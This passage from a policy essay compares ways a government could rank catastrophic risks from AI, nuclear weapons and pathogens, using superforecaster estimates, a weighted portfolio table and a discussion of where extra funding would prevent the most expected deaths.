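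Ranking by extinction risk alone is the hardest of these rules for a government to defend. Under it, preventing a war that kills 2 billion people counts for almost nothing, and the ranking depends on estimates that nobody can check. On the superforecasters' figures, AI accounts for 82% of the combined extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Using the AI estimate of the best-scoring superforecasters instead lowers that share to 51%. The rule also leaves out the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so even a longtermist has reason to want a broader measure.

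A fixed death-toll threshold is the simplest rule to administer. At 10 million deaths, enough wars and pandemics have occurred to support estimates for those hazards, but AI has no record. At 800 million, officials have to rely on forecasts for every hazard. Moving the threshold can also change the ranking, which gives people who want a particular hazard prioritized a reason to lobby over it.

Ranking hazards by expected deaths requires more data than the other measures, but its greatest strength is political. A minister can defend it to people who disagree about population ethics, since nearly all of them agree that more deaths are worse than fewer. It also has no threshold, such as a minimum death toll, that anyone could lobby to change.

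The next table shows how a portfolio could work. It uses the superforecasters' figures, with a toll of 30% for catastrophes that leave survivors, and gives each hazard's share of the combined total for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens.

| Measure | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 82% | 16% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Expected deaths | 33% | 46% | 20% |
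| Equal weight on all three | 47% | 38% | 15% |

AI comes first in this portfolio, although it comes second to nuclear weapons on two of the three measures. AI leads whenever extinction gets more than about 22% of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally. With the specialists' figures, AI leads under any weighting. The figures in the pathogen column are too low for practical use because they leave out pandemics that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

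A portfolio limits how far one doubtful number can move the result. Using the best-scoring superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction lowers AI's share of the portfolio from 47% to about 35%. That is a smaller drop than under the extinction rule, but it still puts nuclear weapons first. The weights are partly arbitrary, however, and the measures overlap because all three count extinction. A government could avoid the overlap by dropping the threshold, starting from expected deaths and multiplying the deaths from extinction by a published weight such as 2 or 5. Critics could then see how much of AI's priority came from the forecasts and how much from a moral judgement. Permanent disempowerment would need its own estimate and weight.

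### Where should the next dollar go?

None of these rankings is enough to decide how to spend money, because a large risk can be hard to reduce or already well funded. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes. They also asked how participants would divide $50 billion for preventing catastrophes if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention.

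Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of the extra money and the extra researchers, with one exception. On the $50 billion question, superforecasters gave AI the most before the tournament, but afterwards they gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most. Experts gave AI the most both times. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was underfunded at the time.

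Extra money may prevent more deaths when spent on a hazard with fewer expected deaths. With a toll of 30%, the superforecasters' figures imply 100 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 72 million from AI. Suppose another $1 billion would remove 0.01% of the nuclear risk but 0.02% of the AI risk, because fewer people had worked on AI and easy projects remained. The money would prevent 10,000 expected deaths if spent on nuclear work and 14,400 if spent on AI.

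That advantage can disappear as funding changes. Ord estimated that the world spent only $10 million to $50 million on existential risk from AI in 2020, and the tournament's answers date from 2022. Since then, AI safety has attracted far more attention and nuclear work has lost a major donor, so the same superforecasters might now spend the next dollar elsewhere. Costs also differ between hazards. Shulman and Thornley treat AI as the largest of their three risks, yet it accounts for only about 3% of the itemised costs in their package, because they expect research on AI safety and governance to cost much less than monitoring a whole country's water for new diseases.
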